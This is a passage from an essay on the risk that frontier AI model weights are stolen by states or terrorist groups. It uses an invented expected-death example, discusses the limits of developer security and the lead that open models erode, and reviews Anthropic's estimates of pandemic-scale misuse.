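More surprisingly, the leak adds 4 expected deaths (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 5,000), ten times as many as the state's own use and twice as many as direct theft by the group. The state doesn't have to attack anyone to cause these deaths, so someone who is sure that governments would never use a stolen model for mass killing should still worry about state theft, unless they also think governments are very good at keeping stolen models secret.

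### Security that stops only weaker thieves

Most developers can realistically hope to stop criminals and small groups soon, and top intelligence services much later, if at all. In the example, cutting the group's chance of theft to 0.1 percent reduces total expected deaths by about four-fifths, from 2.4 to 0.5, even though the state's share doesn't change. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the state's copy leaks, the total falls only from 6.4 to 4.5, because the group can still get the model from the state. The benefit of stopping weaker thieves then depends partly on how well a foreign intelligence service guards its copy.

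Intermediate security is more useful than this two-way comparison suggests, because states differ too. Measures that stop a skilled criminal gang will often stop the hackers of a poor dictatorship, and dictatorships with weak scientific establishments have more to gain from the model than the great powers. North Korea, whose hackers have stolen large sums, is an exception. Some of Anthropic's controls would slow down even a strong attacker. According to ai.rud.is, the ten controls on the company's August list include limits on how fast data can leave the network and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

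Reviewing the August assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic left states out of scope while running an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released. He is right that the case for excluding states gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic seems to agree in principle. It has begun two projects in what its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls "moonshot R&D," which its current policy describes as a search for unconventional ways to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers.

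A single company may not be able to manage this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and meetings with more than 20 leaders and experts in the field, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as the most important priority. The paper also proposes public investment in protections that companies can't justify commercially. It discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services, but Anthropic's admission that no developer can keep out states supports the same conclusion.

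Deterring theft would be harder than deterring massacres. Governments constantly spy on one another and rarely face serious consequences, and a theft that kills no one is unlikely to provoke a severe response. Twenty-eight countries responded to a nerve agent attack in an English city mainly by expelling diplomats, and they would probably not do more over stolen files. A developer should therefore put most of its effort into making its models hard to steal.

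### If anyone can download a similar model

Preventing the theft of a model matters only while that model is better than what the thief can get for free. Generous and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that denying people access to AI's dangerous insights seemed impossible for the moment, because safeguards were brittle, open models were close behind the leading ones, and the United States could not control what other countries released. According to ai.rud.is, the open model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though this is only an opinion.

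If open models are some months behind, keeping a model's weights safe gives developers roughly that many months before people can download something comparable. That time can still be valuable because developers can use it to improve defenses against the new model's abilities, and each new model gives them a new lead. But a theft that would be disastrous in the month of release may hardly matter a year later, so developers should protect their newest models most heavily.

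Open release also changes which users are the main worry. In the invented example, suppose the state and the group can both download an equally useful model, so each has a 100 percent chance of getting it. Expected deaths rise to 1 for the state and 100 for the group. The state's chance of attempting an attack would have to reach 20 percent before it became the greater danger. This favors the usual view that terrorists are the main problem, but only because nobody would need to steal the model.

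The line between theft and open release is not always clear. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish model weights, of copying its models by training on their outputs, rather than by taking the weights. If the accusation is correct, some of what Anthropic guards may reach the public without a break-in.

### Thousands of deaths or millions

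The attacks in this history killed hundreds or thousands of people, though Japan's germ attacks on China may have killed many more. AI developers are mostly concerned with much deadlier events. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Its February assessment quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from the pandemic, which is at least 1,400 times the usual estimate of deaths at Halabja.

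Most of the evidence also concerns the wrong type of weapon. Gas and anthrax don't spread from person to person, and Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It thinks chemical attacks would reach a catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks, which others would have a chance to detect. In Syria, hundreds of chemical attacks killed far fewer people than a pandemic would, which supports the point about scale. But the attacks continued for years after outsiders knew about them, so detection doesn't guarantee that attacks will stop.

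No government is known to have deliberately started a pandemic, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely one is to try. A contagious disease could kill a government's own people, which is a stronger reason for restraint than most of the governments in this history had. But the Soviet Union still worked on smallpox, and a ruler might convince himself that a vaccine would protect his side.

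In its August assessment, Anthropic tried to estimate the danger anyway. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that each threat actor would try to make something much worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance per decade that someone would then release the result, deliberately or not, at 5 to 20 percent. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall range he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times as high, which is consistent with about ten threat actors.

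Mowshowitz thinks the estimates for attempt and release are too low, particularly for large nations and for accidents. He may be too hard on the attempt estimate, since most biological weapons programs had far more modest aims than making something worse than COVID-19. His argument about accidents is stronger. The Soviet Union accidentally released smallpox and anthrax. Those outbreaks stayed fairly small, but one caused by a pathogen worse than COVID-19 might not, and fear of retaliation would not prevent an accidental release.
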